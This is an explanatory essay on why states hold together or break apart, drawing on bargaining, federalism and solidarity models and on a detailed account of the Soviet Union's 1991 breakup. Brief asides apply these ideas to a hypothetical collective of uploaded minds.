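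The model is least reliable where a collective would differ most from a peaceful democracy. It assumes that nobody can force a person to stay in a country. Alesina and Spolaore argue that dictators who need the support of less than half the population will rule countries larger than the efficient size. Friedman replies that a dictator whom any aggrieved group could kill must keep everyone content, which would make dictatorships as small as democracies. Which argument applies to a digital collective could depend on whether discontented members could threaten whoever controlled their electricity.

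The model also takes people's wishes as given and leaves out identity. Spolaore notes that religion strongly influenced the borders of the Low Countries, but language and money now matter more in Belgian politics. Identity can also divide people who want nearly the same policies. Norway and Sweden shared a king, a Lutheran faith and languages that each side could largely understand. Their final dispute was over whether Norway could have its own consuls abroad. When Norwegians voted on ending the union in 1905, about 368,000 were in favour and 184 were against. Two groups of copies could likewise agree on nearly every law and still want to make those laws separately.

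## What keeps a state together when some of its parts would rather leave?

Sweden and Norway both called up troops in 1905, but they negotiated, and Sweden let Norway leave their union. Most governments try harder than Sweden did to keep territory, and many countries contain regions that would leave if they were free to. Governments hold these regions by force, by federal bargains, by building a shared identity and by controlling the rules for leaving.

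### Force and broken promises

War is expensive, so a province and its central government should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail. Suppose they are disputing revenue worth 1,000, the province has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 50. The province can then expect 550 from fighting and the central government 350, so both would do better with any settlement that gives the province between 550 and 650.

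One reason bargaining fails is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has good reason to bluff. A small group may even fight a war it expects to lose to deter others from trying to rule it, and Fearon gives the Chechens as an example. Governments worry about their reputations too. The political scientist Barbara Walter found in 2006 that they are less willing to make concessions to one separatist group when many other groups in the country might follow.

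Even when both sides are fully informed, they can end up fighting because one of them could later break a deal that would benefit both. This is called a commitment problem. Suppose the revenue in the example arrives at 100 a year for ten years, and the centre is rebuilding its army. The province has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 50, or 550, to the province. If it waits a year, a war over the remaining revenue will be worth only 0.2 × 900 − 50, or 130, and the centre will have no reason to give it more than that. Even if the centre hands over all of this year's revenue, the province gets only 230 by waiting. The centre would promise 600 to avoid the war, but nothing would make it keep the promise once its army was rebuilt.

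In Fearon's general version, which has no final year, the weakening side prefers war when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value both sides put on next year relative to this year, and c is the cost of war to the weakening side, measured in years of the disputed revenue. If δ is 0.9 and the rival's chance is about to rise from 40% to 80%, the left side is 0.32. If a war would cost two years of revenue, the right side is only 0.02, so the province would still fight. It would do so even if it didn't expect an attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's phrase.

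Fearon was writing about wars between countries, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. A region in dispute with its own government is in much the same position, because the government that normally enforces agreements is the other party to the dispute.

Nigeria in 1967 fits this account fairly well. After two coups and the massacre of thousands of Igbo people in the north, the leaders of the mainly Igbo Eastern Region wanted control of their own security. At a meeting in Aburi, Ghana, in January, Nigeria's military rulers agreed to give the regions much more power. The two sides soon disagreed about the terms, and the federal government's version let it override a region in an emergency. In May the government announced it would divide the four regions into twelve states, which would cut the Igbo heartland off from the coast and most of the oil. Three days later the East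 declared independence as Biafra. Federal forces blockaded it and won in January 1970. Estimates of the dead range from half a million to three million, most of whom died of hunger and disease.

The East's leaders had reason to think they would never again be as strong as they were that May. But they misjudged how much foreign help they would get, so bad information may explain the war just as well as a broken promise does. The idea of a commitment problem is easily stretched to cover such cases. Powell (2006) warns that it becomes a "catch-all label" if the cases share nothing except that nobody could make a binding promise. Powell traces Fearon's different versions to a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, which researchers can at least look for. Even when such a shift occurs, *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient,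 so chance partly determines which disputes turn violent.

If rapid shifts in power make a state harder to hold together, a digital collective could be harder to hold together than any human state. A faction that acquired more computers could double its numbers in a day by copying itself, and the other factions would know this in advance.

One remedy is for the side gaining strength to give some of it away. Fearon notes that when one European power won territory, it used to let the others gain something in compensation. Inside a state, this might mean letting a region keep its own troops, courts or tax office, though a region also needs these to secede.

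### Federal rules that enforce themselves

A federation is an attempt to write such a compromise into law. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker described it as a bargain between politicians. Those who propose it want a larger state but are unable or unwilling to create one by force. Those who accept give up some independence, usually because they want protection from an outside threat. No higher authority enforces the bargain, so it lasts only while both levels of government benefit from keeping it.

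De Figueiredo and Weingast's *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (1997) describes two opposite ways a federation can fail. The centre may grow strong enough to take whatever it likes from the member states, or the members may enjoy the benefits of union without contributing. Fixing one problem tends to cause the other. If the members give the centre the power to punish those who don't contribute, it can also use that power to take from them.

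Their analysis begins with members who have no central government at all. Each can contribute 1 to a common project such as defence. Every contribution produces a benefit of β, which is greater than 1, and all n members share the benefits equally. A member that stops contributing saves its 1 and still gets a share of what the rest provide, but the others then stop contributing for good. If members value next year at δ times this year, and δβ is less than 1, cooperation can last only if n is no larger than

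n* = β(1 − δ)/(1 − δβ)

With β = 1.2 and δ = 0.8, cooperation is limited to six members. In a group of seven, a member gains more from cheating once than it would lose later. Cooperation is harder if members can't see who has contributed. If δβ is 1 or more, there is no limit, so with the same β, members who valued next year at 84% of this year could cooperate in any number without a central government. Very long-lived minds might be that patient, but patience would not help them work out who was cheating.

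When members are too numerous or too impatient to cooperate without enforcement, they need a centre that can detect and punish cheating. How much the centre then takes from them depends largely on how hard it is to leave. A member that can leave easily can refuse a bad deal, so the centre gains by making exit harder, and it takes the most from the members that would find leaving hardest. In a voluntary union, though, states refuse to join if exit would be ruinous, because they can't trust the centre to restrain itself. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* applies the argument to Russia, where an overly strong centre could take so much that the regions had little left to gain from the federal bargain.

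A constitution can help member states resist abuse by the central government. If each state had its own idea of what counted as abuse, the government could exploit them one at a time while the others stood by. A written limit on its power lets all the states recognise the same abuse and respond together.

Under the Articles of Confederation, in force in the United States from 1781 to 1789, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. Many states didn't pay, and Rhode Island blocked a national import duty by itself in 1782. The Constitution of 1789 let Congress tax, listed the national government's powers and left the rest to the states.

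In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. De Figueiredo and Weingast interpret the doctrine behind this, nullification, as an attempt to let states exit without penalty. If every state could ignore any law it disliked, each would stop contributing and the union would dissolve. President Jackson threatened to use force and Congress lowered the tariff, but de Figueiredo and Weingast credit the settlement mostly to a new consensus that the national government should leave most economic matters to the states.

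That consensus also protected slavery, so much of the burden of American unity fell on the two million people then enslaved in the South. The consensus broke down when the free states became strong enough to elect a president without any southern votes. Early in 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have protected slavery in the existing slave states forever. Seven states had already declared that they were leaving, and none came back, because they expected a stronger North to break the promise. Rules that have been self-enforcing for decades can stop being so when the balance of power changes.

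Jenna Bednar argues in *The Robust Federation* (2009) that no single safeguard can handle every kind of cheating. The threat of secession might deter a centre from abolishing the states, but it is too drastic a response to minor overreach, so the centre can get away with a lot of it. Courts, elections and political parties can punish smaller offences, and each can make up for some of the others' failures. For example, a court may be slow or biased, but voters can still learn from its ruling that a government has exceeded its powers. Her argument suggests that a collective with one perfect constitutional court would be less safe than one with several mediocre checks.

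### Solidarity and its decay

All these bargains assume that members keep asking whether they are better off in the union. People who think of themselves as one nation ask this less often. Writing in 1377, the North African historian Ibn Khaldun called the willingness to fight and make sacrifices for one's group *asabiyya*, usually translated as group solidarity. He argued that dynasties rise and fall mainly because this solidarity grows and decays.

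In Ibn Khaldun's account, desert tribes have strong solidarity because their members survive only by defending one another. This lets them conquer richer, settled people who have left fighting to paid soldiers. The conquerors then move into the cities. Their ruler starts to see his kinsmen as rivals, pushes them aside and hires outsiders to protect him. His grandchildren have never known the hardship that held the tribe together, and they raise taxes to pay for their guards and luxuries. Ibn Khaldun thought the process usually took three generations of about forty years each. The Almoravids, Berbers from the Sahara, roughly fit the pattern. They founded Marrakesh around 1070 and extended their rule into Spain, but lost the city in 1147 to the Almohads, a new movement from the mountains to the south.

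Turchin, in *Historical Dynamics* (2003), turned a version of this theory into two equations, which Cheon and Poghosyan (2015), in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, give as:

dA/dt = cSA(1 − A/h) − a

dS/dt = r(1 − A/2b)S(1 − S)

A is the size of a polity and S is its average solidarity, from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the polity's growth rate. The term cSA, in which c is a rate constant, makes larger and more united polities grow faster. The bracket (1 − A/h) slows this growth as the polity approaches h, the largest size it can sustain. The last term, a, is a constant loss, for example to rival states.

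The second equation gives the change in solidarity, at a pace set by r. The factor S(1 − S) makes the change slow when almost nobody or almost everybody cooperates. The sign of (1 − A/2b) determines whether solidarity rises or falls. Turchin assumes that solidarity grows near a hostile border and decays in the safe interior, and b is the width of the border zone. In a small polity most people live near the border, so average solidarity rises. Once the polity's size, A, exceeds 2b, decay in the interior exceeds growth near the border, and average solidarity falls.

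Suppose that h and c are 1, a is 0.03, b is 0.2 and r is 0.25. Solidarity (S) starts to fall when the polity reaches a size of 0.4, but the polity keeps growing because it still has plenty of solidarity left. At a size of 0.8, it starts to shrink only when S drops below about 0.19. Solidarity keeps falling until the polity is back under 0.4, and because the polity loses territory only long after it starts losing solidarity, there is usually too little left by then to prevent collapse.

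In a spatial version of the model, small groups occupy the squares of a grid and attack their neighbours. The online tutorial *Model 12* gives Turchin's rules. A group's solidarity grows when it borders a different empire and otherwise drops by 10% each round. Its strength in battle is its empire's area multiplied by the empire's average solidarity, reduced the farther the group is from the imperial centre. An empire dissolves if its average solidarity gets too low.

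Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 6* reports that if strength fades quickly with distance, several medium-sized empires coexist with only minor border fights. If it fades slowly, huge empires form and then fall apart, sometimes until none are left. So better transport and communication make empires larger but less stable. The same might be true of a digital collective with fast links if its members' solidarity also depended on having a threatening neighbour, but that is a large assumption to make about software.

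Turchin tested the theory on Europe from the first century to 1900. He divided the continent into about fifty cultural regions and scored each one, century by century, on whether it lay on a frontier between peoples with different religions, languages and ways of life, and on how intense the fighting there was. Large states generally started in regions with high scores, and rarely in regions far from such frontiers. Scoring every region is better than picking out a few favourable examples, but the scores require judgements about how different two peoples were, and Turchin made those judgements already knowing where the empires had arisen.

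Turchin found a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Toward Cliodynamics* (2011), he reports that over 90% of the 65 very large pre-1800 empires he mapped arose in or next to the belt of desert and steppe that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. China was wholly or partly unified fourteen times, and all but one of the unifying dynasties came from the north, near the steppe. But horses and open plains may be enough to explain the pattern, without solidarity. These tests also show where large states began, and they provide much less evidence about why the states later stayed together or broke up.

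Another modeller could choose different equations. Cheon and Poghosyan add a third quantity for cultural assets such as religion and science, which build up more slowly than solidarity and can partly substitute for it. Some simulated polities then recover from their first decline and last indefinitely. Cheon and Poghosyan compare these polities to Egypt and Byzantium, but they did not fit the model to data on either. Turchin cautions that a resemblance between simulated and real empires does not prove that they have the same causes, since any pattern could have many explanations.

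### Do outside threats unite a state?

If Turchin is right, a state needs enemies to hold together. According to Econlib, he thinks the settlers' long conflict with Native Americans united early Americans by encouraging Europeans of different origins to see themselves as one people. Riker likewise thought states rarely agreed to federate unless they faced a threat.

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin and colleagues, 2013) proposes that institutions that hold large societies together spread, despite being burdensome to maintain, because societies without them lost wars. The researchers simulated this on a map of Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500, with cavalry and other military technology spreading outwards from where it first appeared. *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) reports that the full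 model explains 65% of the variation in where large states existed, compared with 48% without mountains. If military technology starts in random places, the model predicts nothing useful. Both war and geography clearly matter in these results, but a model can predict where empires existed without showing what held them together.

More direct evidence comes from the European Union, where the economist Kai Gehring compared opinion surveys from before and after Russia first invaded Ukraine in 2014. In Estonia and Latvia, which border Russia and have large Russian-speaking minorities, identification with the EU rose relative to less exposed member states. But this was a change in survey answers over a few years, and none of these countries was considering leaving.

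But threats have also pulled states apart. In AD 260 the Persians captured the Roman emperor Valerian while Germanic peoples were raiding across the Rhine. The Rhine army proclaimed its own commander, Postumus, emperor, and Gaul, Britain and Spain stayed outside Rome's control for most of the next fourteen years. People on each frontier wanted an emperor close enough to defend them, and one emperor could not be near every frontier. This is compatible with Turchin's model, in which the groups with the most solidarity live on the border and can become the core of a rival state.

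A shared enemy may also fail to hold a union together. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958 as the United Arab Republic, and both saw Israel as an enemy throughout the union. Syrian officers, tired of taking orders from Cairo, ended it in 1961. The United States fought its civil war while its settlers were still fighting Native Americans in the West. A state's enemy can even help a region leave, as India did in 1971 when it sent its army to support Bangladesh against Pakistan.

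In a 1976 review of the research, the political scientist Arthur Stein concluded that conflict with outsiders unites a group only if the group already has some cohesion, the threat affects all its members, and they believe that acting together will help. The Roman Empire in 260 did not meet the last two conditions, since raids on the Rhine did not endanger Egypt and help from Italy was slow to reach Gaul. Stein's conditions suggest that a threat can further divide a group that lacks cohesion to begin with.

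### Building a nation

Some states have created a shared identity without relying on an enemy. The sociologist Andreas Wimmer, in *Nation Building* (2018), argues that people identify with a country when their own leaders share power and the government provides them with public services. In his account, this identification grows out of political alliances. A villager supports a local leader, who supports a minister, who gets the village a school or a road. If such alliances connect every ethnic group to the capital, no group has much reason to leave.

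Wimmer compares pairs of countries to learn why some governments build these alliances and others don't. After independence in 1966, Botswana's government built wells, clinics and schools throughout the country, so politicians from every group had reason to join the ruling party. Somalia's government had less to offer, and its politicians favoured their own clans. In Switzerland, clubs and reading societies had spread across the language regions before the modern state was founded in 1848, and politicians could recruit supporters through them in every language. Belgium's clubs were mostly French-speaking when the country became independent in 1830, and Dutch speakers remained at a disadvantage for generations.

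The third comparison is between China and Russia. Educated Chinese from different provinces could not always understand one another's speech, but they could read the same script, so they could more easily form alliances across the empire. Russia's subjects wrote in many languages and tended to organise with people who wrote in the same one.

Wimmer also tested the argument on data from most of the world's countries since 1945. Governments excluded fewer ethnic groups from power where literacy was higher and railways were more extensive, both of which he uses as measures of public services. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a government that already has support everywhere can more easily build railways everywhere. Many of the governments that provided good services had also inherited their administrations from precolonial states. A country that is already breaking up can't acquire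 such a history, and Wimmer thinks nation-building takes generations.

### Permission to leave

A constitution can forbid secession, allow it or leave it unaddressed. Spain's is based on the nation's "indissoluble unity", and in 2017 the courts and police acted against Catalan leaders who held an independence referendum. The American constitution doesn't mention secession, but in 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not leave on its own. Ethiopia's constitution of 1995 gives every "nation, nationality and people" a right to secede. Two-thirds of the group's legislature must vote for it, and the federal government then has up to three years to organise a referendum, where secession needs a simple majority.

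The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991), argues against including a right to secede in a constitution. A region that could lawfully leave could threaten to do so in every dispute over a tax or a dam, and the richest regions would have the most leverage. The others would hesitate to invest in shared projects that might soon be in a foreign country. Voters would also have to judge ordinary policies partly by their effect on the next secession campaign. Sunstein compares a ban on secession to a promise people make to guard against their own later temptations. He accepts that secession is sometimes morally justified, for example as an escape from oppression, but thinks an oppressed region can secede on those grounds without a constitutional right to do so.

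The philosopher Daniel Weinstock replied in 2001 that leaving secession out of the constitution doesn't keep it out of politics. Regions threaten to leave anyway, and there is no agreed procedure to test whether they mean it. Weinstock would allow secession but make it slow and difficult, so that a region could not use the threat to bargain over every tax. A guaranteed right to leave might also make a minority feel safe enough to stay. De Figueiredo and Weingast's work partly supports both sides. A federation fails if members can leave freely, because it can no longer make them contribute, but a central government will exploit members who cannot leave at all.

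Nevis, an island of about 10,000 people in the federation of Saint Kitts and Nevis, has tried the kind of procedure that Weinstock recommends. The federation's constitution lets Nevis leave if two-thirds of its voters agree. In 1998 about 62% voted for independence, so the island stayed in a federation that a simple majority rule would have ended. The high threshold also reduces the problem in Alesina and Spolaore's model, where a bare majority can vote for a split that leaves people worse off on average.

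Canada worked out its rules on secession after Quebec nearly voted to leave. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, on a question that many people found confusing. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that Quebec had no right to leave on its own, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. The court deliberately did not say how large a clear majority had to be. A federal law passed in 2000 left that decision to the House of Commons, where Quebec's members are a minority, and Quebec passed its own law stating that 50% plus one vote is enough. The two sides would therefore disagree about whether a narrow vote to leave had succeeded.

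Too few constitutions include a right to secede for a useful statistical comparison, and the countries that have one are unusual. Ethiopia adopted its clause after ethnic movements won a long civil war, while the Soviet Union had one for decades when no republic could safely use it. Ethiopia's clause did not prevent a war between the federal government and the region of Tigray from 2020 to 2022, in which hundreds of thousands of people may have died. Tigray's leaders had not formally invoked their right to leave. If they had, the constitution would have required them to wait for the federal government to organise a referendum.

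## Why did the Soviet Union break up in 1991?

For decades, no Soviet republic could safely use its constitutional right to secede. Then all fifteen became independent within two years. In *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State*, the political scientist Mark Beissinger thinks nearly every Western expert asked in 1987 would have called a breakup highly unlikely, if not impossible. The breakup is a good test of theories about secession because many very different regions faced the same government and the same reforms at the same time.

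### How the union was built

The Bolsheviks founded the Soviet Union in 1922 on most of the territory of the Russian Empire. By 1989 it had 22 nationalities with more than a million members each. Fifteen nationalities had a union republic named after them, such as Ukraine, Estonia or Uzbekistan, with its own borders, parliament, ministries, police and schools. Twenty autonomous republics, for peoples such as the Tatars and the Chechens, ranked below these. They had fewer powers and, unlike the union republics, no right to leave.

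Every union republic except Russia also had its own Communist Party. Russia contained just over half of the Soviet population, so a separate Russian party could have rivalled the central one.

In practice the republics had little independence. The central party chose their leaders, and Moscow's ministries ran the main industries. People who called for independence went to labour camps or psychiatric hospitals, and in 1962 soldiers shot striking workers in Novocherkassk. Moscow also rewarded loyalty. It let local party bosses run their republics much as they liked, and many became petty dictators, according to the economist Marvin Suesse in *Accounting for the Size of Nations* (2014). Direct payments from Moscow made up 18–25% of government revenue in the Central Asian republics.

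### From reform to independence

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and hoped to save the system by reforming it. From late 1986 his policy of *glasnost*, or openness, relaxed censorship and allowed small demonstrations. The first huge ones came in February 1988, when up to a million people in the Armenian capital demanded that Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region of Azerbaijan, join Armenia. They wanted to move a border inside the union, not to leave it.

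That summer a party conference approved partly competitive elections and a right to demonstrate. Opposition movements called popular fronts were forming in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which Stalin had annexed in 1940. In November Estonia's parliament declared sovereignty, meaning that its own laws took precedence over Soviet ones, but it did not declare independence.

In April 1989 soldiers attacked demonstrators in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, and killed about twenty people. Public outrage made Moscow reluctant to use the army in this way again. That autumn the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and Gorbachev did not intervene to save them.

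The republics elected new parliaments in 1990, and nationalists or their sympathisers won almost everywhere outside Azerbaijan and Central Asia. Lithuania declared full independence in March, and Gorbachev responded with an economic blockade. In June the Russian parliament, under its new chairman Boris Yeltsin, declared Russia sovereign. By the end of the year every republic had done the same. The republics and the central government each claimed that their own laws took precedence, and republics began to withhold taxes.

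In January 1991 Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Lithuania's capital, and Yeltsin publicly took Lithuania's side. Two months later more than three-quarters of voters in nine republics supported keeping a reformed union, while the other six refused to hold the vote. Gorbachev then negotiated a treaty that would have given the republics most powers. On 18 August, two days before the first leaders were due to sign it, the head of the KGB and several senior ministers had Gorbachev detained at his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they sent tanks into Moscow. Yeltsin led the resistance from the Russian parliament building, officers refused to attack it, and the coup collapsed within three days.

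The coup fits Fearon's account of commitment problems fairly well. Its leaders still controlled the army and the police but expected to lose much of that power once the treaty took effect, so they acted while they could. Their failure weakened the central government far more than the treaty would have.

Ukraine declared independence on 24 August, and most of the other republics soon followed. The central government recognised the independence of the three Baltic states in September. Yeltsin banned the Communist Party in Russia and took over the union's ministries one by one. On 1 December more than 90% of Ukraine's voters chose independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus announced that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

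The Central Asian republics did little to cause the breakup. In March over 90% of their voters had supported the union, and Kazakhstan declared independence only on 16 December, after Russia had left. The Baltic states had seceded while the Soviet state was weakened but still functioning, whereas almost none of it existed by the time the remaining republics left in December.

### Where people wanted to leave

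Alesina and Spolaore's model predicts that people are keenest to leave when they differ a lot from the centre and their region has enough taxpayers to support a government. Suesse tested this with Beissinger's database of 5,584 Soviet demonstrations between December 1986 and December 1992. Beissinger compiled it from newspapers, police reports, archives and underground publications, and included only gatherings of more than 100 people.

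Suesse picked out the 1,880 demonstrations that demanded independence or far-reaching autonomy, which took place in 121 of the 184 provinces. He counted protests per million inhabitants so that a province would not seem more separatist just because it had more people. He analysed separately whether a province had any such protests and how many it had, and allowed for differences in education, population density and police repression.

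He then compared the protesters with their leaders by counting separatist declarations from the governments of Russia's provinces and recording the dates of sovereignty declarations across the union.

| Feature of the region | Popular protests | Leaders' declarations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger population | More | More |
| Language more distant from Russian | More | More likely to issue any, but hardly more of them |
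| Higher income | Slightly more, on weak evidence | No more, and perhaps fewer |
| Surrounded by another country if it left | No clear difference | Fewer |
| Larger direct subsidies | Fewer calls for independence, but not for autonomy | Sovereignty declared earlier |

The pattern of protests fit the two main predictions. A province with a Ukrainian-speaking majority would be expected to have about four more protests than a similar province where most people spoke Russian. *Adjusting the Size of Nations* (Suesse, 2019) again found that both size and difference from the centre mattered. Expected gains from trade had no clear effect, and neither did inequality within a republic, though some economists expect poor people in unequal regions to want a separate state that would redistribute more.

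Suesse found that small provinces were much less likely to have any separatist protests, and inferred that a region needs a minimum population to pay for a state. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the smallest provinces would probably have had no protests even if their people were as keen to leave as everyone else. The Soviet Union had only about 6.6 separatist protests per million people over the whole period, which works out to 0.16 for a province of 25,000, about the size of the smallest. Among provinces that did have protests, size had a very small effect.

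Subsidies seem to have bought some loyalty, but at a high price. Suesse estimates that preventing one protest for independence in a province cost 250 roubles per inhabitant, about a third of an average labourer's income in Central Asia. Subsidy figures exist only for whole republics, so this estimate rests on fourteen cases, excluding Russia. The study also can't show whether democracy or the end of the Cold War encouraged secession, because both affected every province at once.

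The theory explains who wanted to leave much better than it explains which republics' leaders tried to. *Shaping the Size of Nations*, another version of the research, finds that popular demand for separation had little causal effect on separatist policy. Leaders may have cared more than the public about their future tax base, or known more about the costs of being surrounded by another country.

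### Why the centre lost control

Many accounts treat Gorbachev's choices as the main cause. The republics had grievances and institutions long before 1985, but nobody could organise around them until he relaxed control. Communist governments that did not open up politically survived, including those of China, Vietnam and Cuba. The order of elections may have mattered too. The political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan argued in 1992 that Spain had stayed together partly because it held free national elections before regional ones. The Soviet republics held competitive elections before any multi-party election for the whole country. Parliament elected Gorbachev as Soviet president, while Yeltsin won the Russian presidency by popular vote in June 1991.

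Gorbachev's reluctance to use force was partly a personal choice, but Suesse points out that he also had practical reasons. His reputation as a reformer depended on respect for the law, commanders disliked using troops against civilians, and many young men were dodging the draft. Suesse's data suggest that repression could either deter separatist protests or provoke them. Provinces with more arrests at unrelated protests were less likely to have separatist protests, while provinces where the authorities had used violence were more likely to have them.

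In *Stealing the State* (1998), the political scientist Steven Solnick compares the behaviour of the officials below Gorbachev to a bank run. Once some officials took state property for themselves and went unpunished, others hurried to do the same before it was all gone. A run like this can destroy a government even if none of its regions wants independence.

Beissinger (2009) replies in *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* that such accounts leave out the millions of people who protested. Gorbachev wanted to reform the union, and it broke up because other people used the freedom he gave them. Demonstrations with nationalist but no democratic demands drew ten times as many people as those with democratic but no nationalist demands. Protests over the economy drew even fewer people, although living standards were falling fast.

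In Beissinger's account, the protests in different republics were connected. When the Estonians declared sovereignty and nobody arrested them, others learned that they could probably do it too. The Baltic movements also spread their methods deliberately, since Moscow would find it harder to suppress ten revolts than one. By June 1988 activists from six nationalities had formed a coordinating committee, and popular fronts on the Baltic model soon appeared in most of the country. Each new revolt stretched the army and police further. Most of the officers who commanded key units during the 1991 coup had already been sent against nationalist unrest elsewhere, and they refused to act against Russians in Moscow.

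Beissinger thinks the Baltic states would easily have been crushed if they had acted alone. It is hard to tell how much the republics influenced one another, because the same reforms reached all of them together and might have set off separate revolts at about the same time. But the shared documents and organisers are good evidence of direct influence, and opinion changed too quickly for long-standing preferences to explain the change. In March 1991, about 70% of Ukraine's voters supported a reformed union, but in December over 90% voted for independence. If members' loyalty depends this much on what they expect others to do, a collective could look secure until shortly before it broke up.

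### Why it broke along the republics' borders

The Soviet Union split into fifteen states along the borders of its fifteen republics. In *Subversive Institutions* (1999), the political scientist Valerie Bunce points out that Europe's other two communist federations, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, also broke up along their internal borders, while Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, which had no such republics, stayed whole. In the federations, power had gradually passed from the central party to the leaders of the republics. When the party failed, these leaders already ran governments and represented nations.

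Philip Roeder's *Soviet Federalism and Ethnic Mobilization* (1991) asks why relatively privileged nationalities made the strongest demands. The federal system might explain this, while resentment of poverty can't. Moscow had trained officials and professionals from each nationality and given them control of its institutions, on condition that they prevented unrest among their own people. When central control weakened, the best-established groups had the most trained people and institutions to press their demands. Roeder's *Where Nation-States Come From* (2007) extends the argument worldwide. Almost all successful campaigns for a new nation-state began in what he calls a segment-state, a territory within a larger state that already had its own political institutions.

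Giving ethnic groups their own regions is far from enough to break up a state. Hughes (2017) stresses that the communist federations were stable for decades, which is puzzling if their design doomed them. Anderson (2014), in *Ethnofederalism*, finds that federations with ethnic regions have succeeded more often than not since 1945. Governments may also give regions to groups that are already strong enough to cause trouble, in which case the regions are partly a result of the danger of breakup.

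### When the largest member turns against the union

The union could have survived the loss of the Baltic states, which had fewer than eight million people between them, but not the loss of Russia. Henry Hale, in *Divided We Stand* (2004), argues that an ethnic federation is most likely to collapse if it has a "core ethnic region". He defines this as an ethnic region with either a majority of the country's population or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than the next largest region's.

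A core region's government can rival the central government because it can claim to speak for so many people. Smaller regions also have less reason to trust the centre's promises, because the core region may be able to force the centre to break them. The largest group can also more easily imagine a country of its own, since the core region already has a country's borders and government offices. Yeltsin's Russia weakened the Soviet Union in all three ways, though Hale notes that a core region can undermine a union even when its leaders are trying to save it.

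Hale checked every ethnic federation he could find since the Second World War. He counted a federation as collapsed if it broke up along most of its internal borders or had a large civil war. Seven of the fourteen with a core region collapsed, compared with none of the thirteen without one. If core regions made no difference, the chance of all seven collapses falling in the first group would be about 1 in 260. But the cases were not independent, since three of the collapses came with the end of European communism and Nigeria appears in both groups under different constitutions. Hale also chose the 20-point threshold knowing how the cases had ended.

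Later events have given the theory mixed support. As of 2004, no federation with a core region had lasted close to twenty years, and Serbia and Montenegro, which Hale considered fragile, separated in 2006. But Belgium and Bosnia have each lasted more than thirty years. Belgium has elaborate rules for sharing power between its language groups, while Bosnia has relied on foreign troops and supervision.

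Russia went through the same economic and political upheaval as the Soviet Union but didn't break up. Ethnic Russians lived across dozens of provinces, so no regional leader could challenge Moscow as Yeltsin had challenged Gorbachev. Russia was also less diverse, since Russians were about four-fifths of its population but only half of the Soviet Union's.

A core region does not always want to leave. Serbia was the largest republic in Yugoslavia, and its leaders fought to keep territory. Beissinger attributes the difference between Russia and Serbia to Russian opinion. Liberals blamed the union for blocking democracy, miners blamed it for shortages, and even some nationalists thought it had exploited Russia. A separate Russian parliament gave Yeltsin the means to break up the union, but he could use them only because so few Russians defended the union.

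### India's different federation

India is at least as diverse as the Soviet Union was, and from 1956 it redrew most of its states around languages. These states have elected parliaments, governments and police forces, much like Soviet republics, yet none has become independent. On Hale's theory, this is partly because India has no core region. Hindi speakers are the largest language group, but they are split among several states, and the largest state has only about a sixth of the country's population.

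India's central government also has more power over whether its states exist. Parliament can divide a state or change its borders by an ordinary law, without the state's consent. The constitution gives no right to secede, and since 1963 candidates have had to swear to uphold the country's integrity. A large party in Tamil Nadu dropped its demand for a separate country that year and won control of the state in 1967. Unlike the Soviet republics, Indian states have been part of a competitive national democracy since 1952, so regional parties can gain power in the national government as well as in their own states.

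India has also used a great deal of force, especially in Kashmir, Punjab and the north-east. In Mizoram the army fought separatists for two decades before a peace agreement in 1986 made their leader head of the state's government. India and the Soviet Union differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered most. But it shows that regions with strong identities and their own governments do not always leave, even when elections are free.

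### What made a republic able to leave

The clearest evidence that legal status mattered comes from regions that wanted to leave but were not union republics. Tatarstan had more than twice as many people as Estonia, a distinct language and a large oil industry, and in 1992 most of its voters supported sovereignty. But it was an autonomous republic within Russia, and foreign governments recognised only the fifteen union republics. In 1994 it settled for a treaty that gave it more control over its own affairs. Chechnya, another autonomous republic, did break away in practice, but no major power recognised it, and Russia reconquered it in a war that began in 1999.

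The union republics also differed from Tatarstan in geography. Stalin had said in 1936 that a union republic must lie on the country's outer border, because otherwise its right to leave would be meaningless. Tatarstan is surrounded by Russia, so an independent Tatarstan would have depended on Russia for almost all of its trade. The republics that left had borders that outsiders accepted, routes to the rest of the world, and governments that could pass laws and collect taxes without Moscow. Their leaders could also keep their jobs after independence, and many did. Leonid Kravchuk, who had run the Ukrainian Communist Party's propaganda against nationalism, became the first president of independent Ukraine.

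The Central Asian republics became independent without much popular anger, so anger was not essential to the breakup. A digital collective could likewise unintentionally create units that are able to leave, for example if each data centre had its own power supply, member records and elected council. If one data centre held half the members, its council might also be able to take over the work of the common government, as Russia did, and the other centres would then become independent whether they wanted to or not.

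## Would copies of one uploaded mind stay loyal to one another?

Copies of one upload would begin without the separate languages, histories and grievances that the Soviet republics had long before they could leave. Shulman thinks such copies could form groups more united than any human state, and that competition would favour these groups. The economist Robin Hanson expects copies to trust one another more than relatives do, but doubts this trust could unite a whole civilisation.

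### Why self-sacrifice would pay

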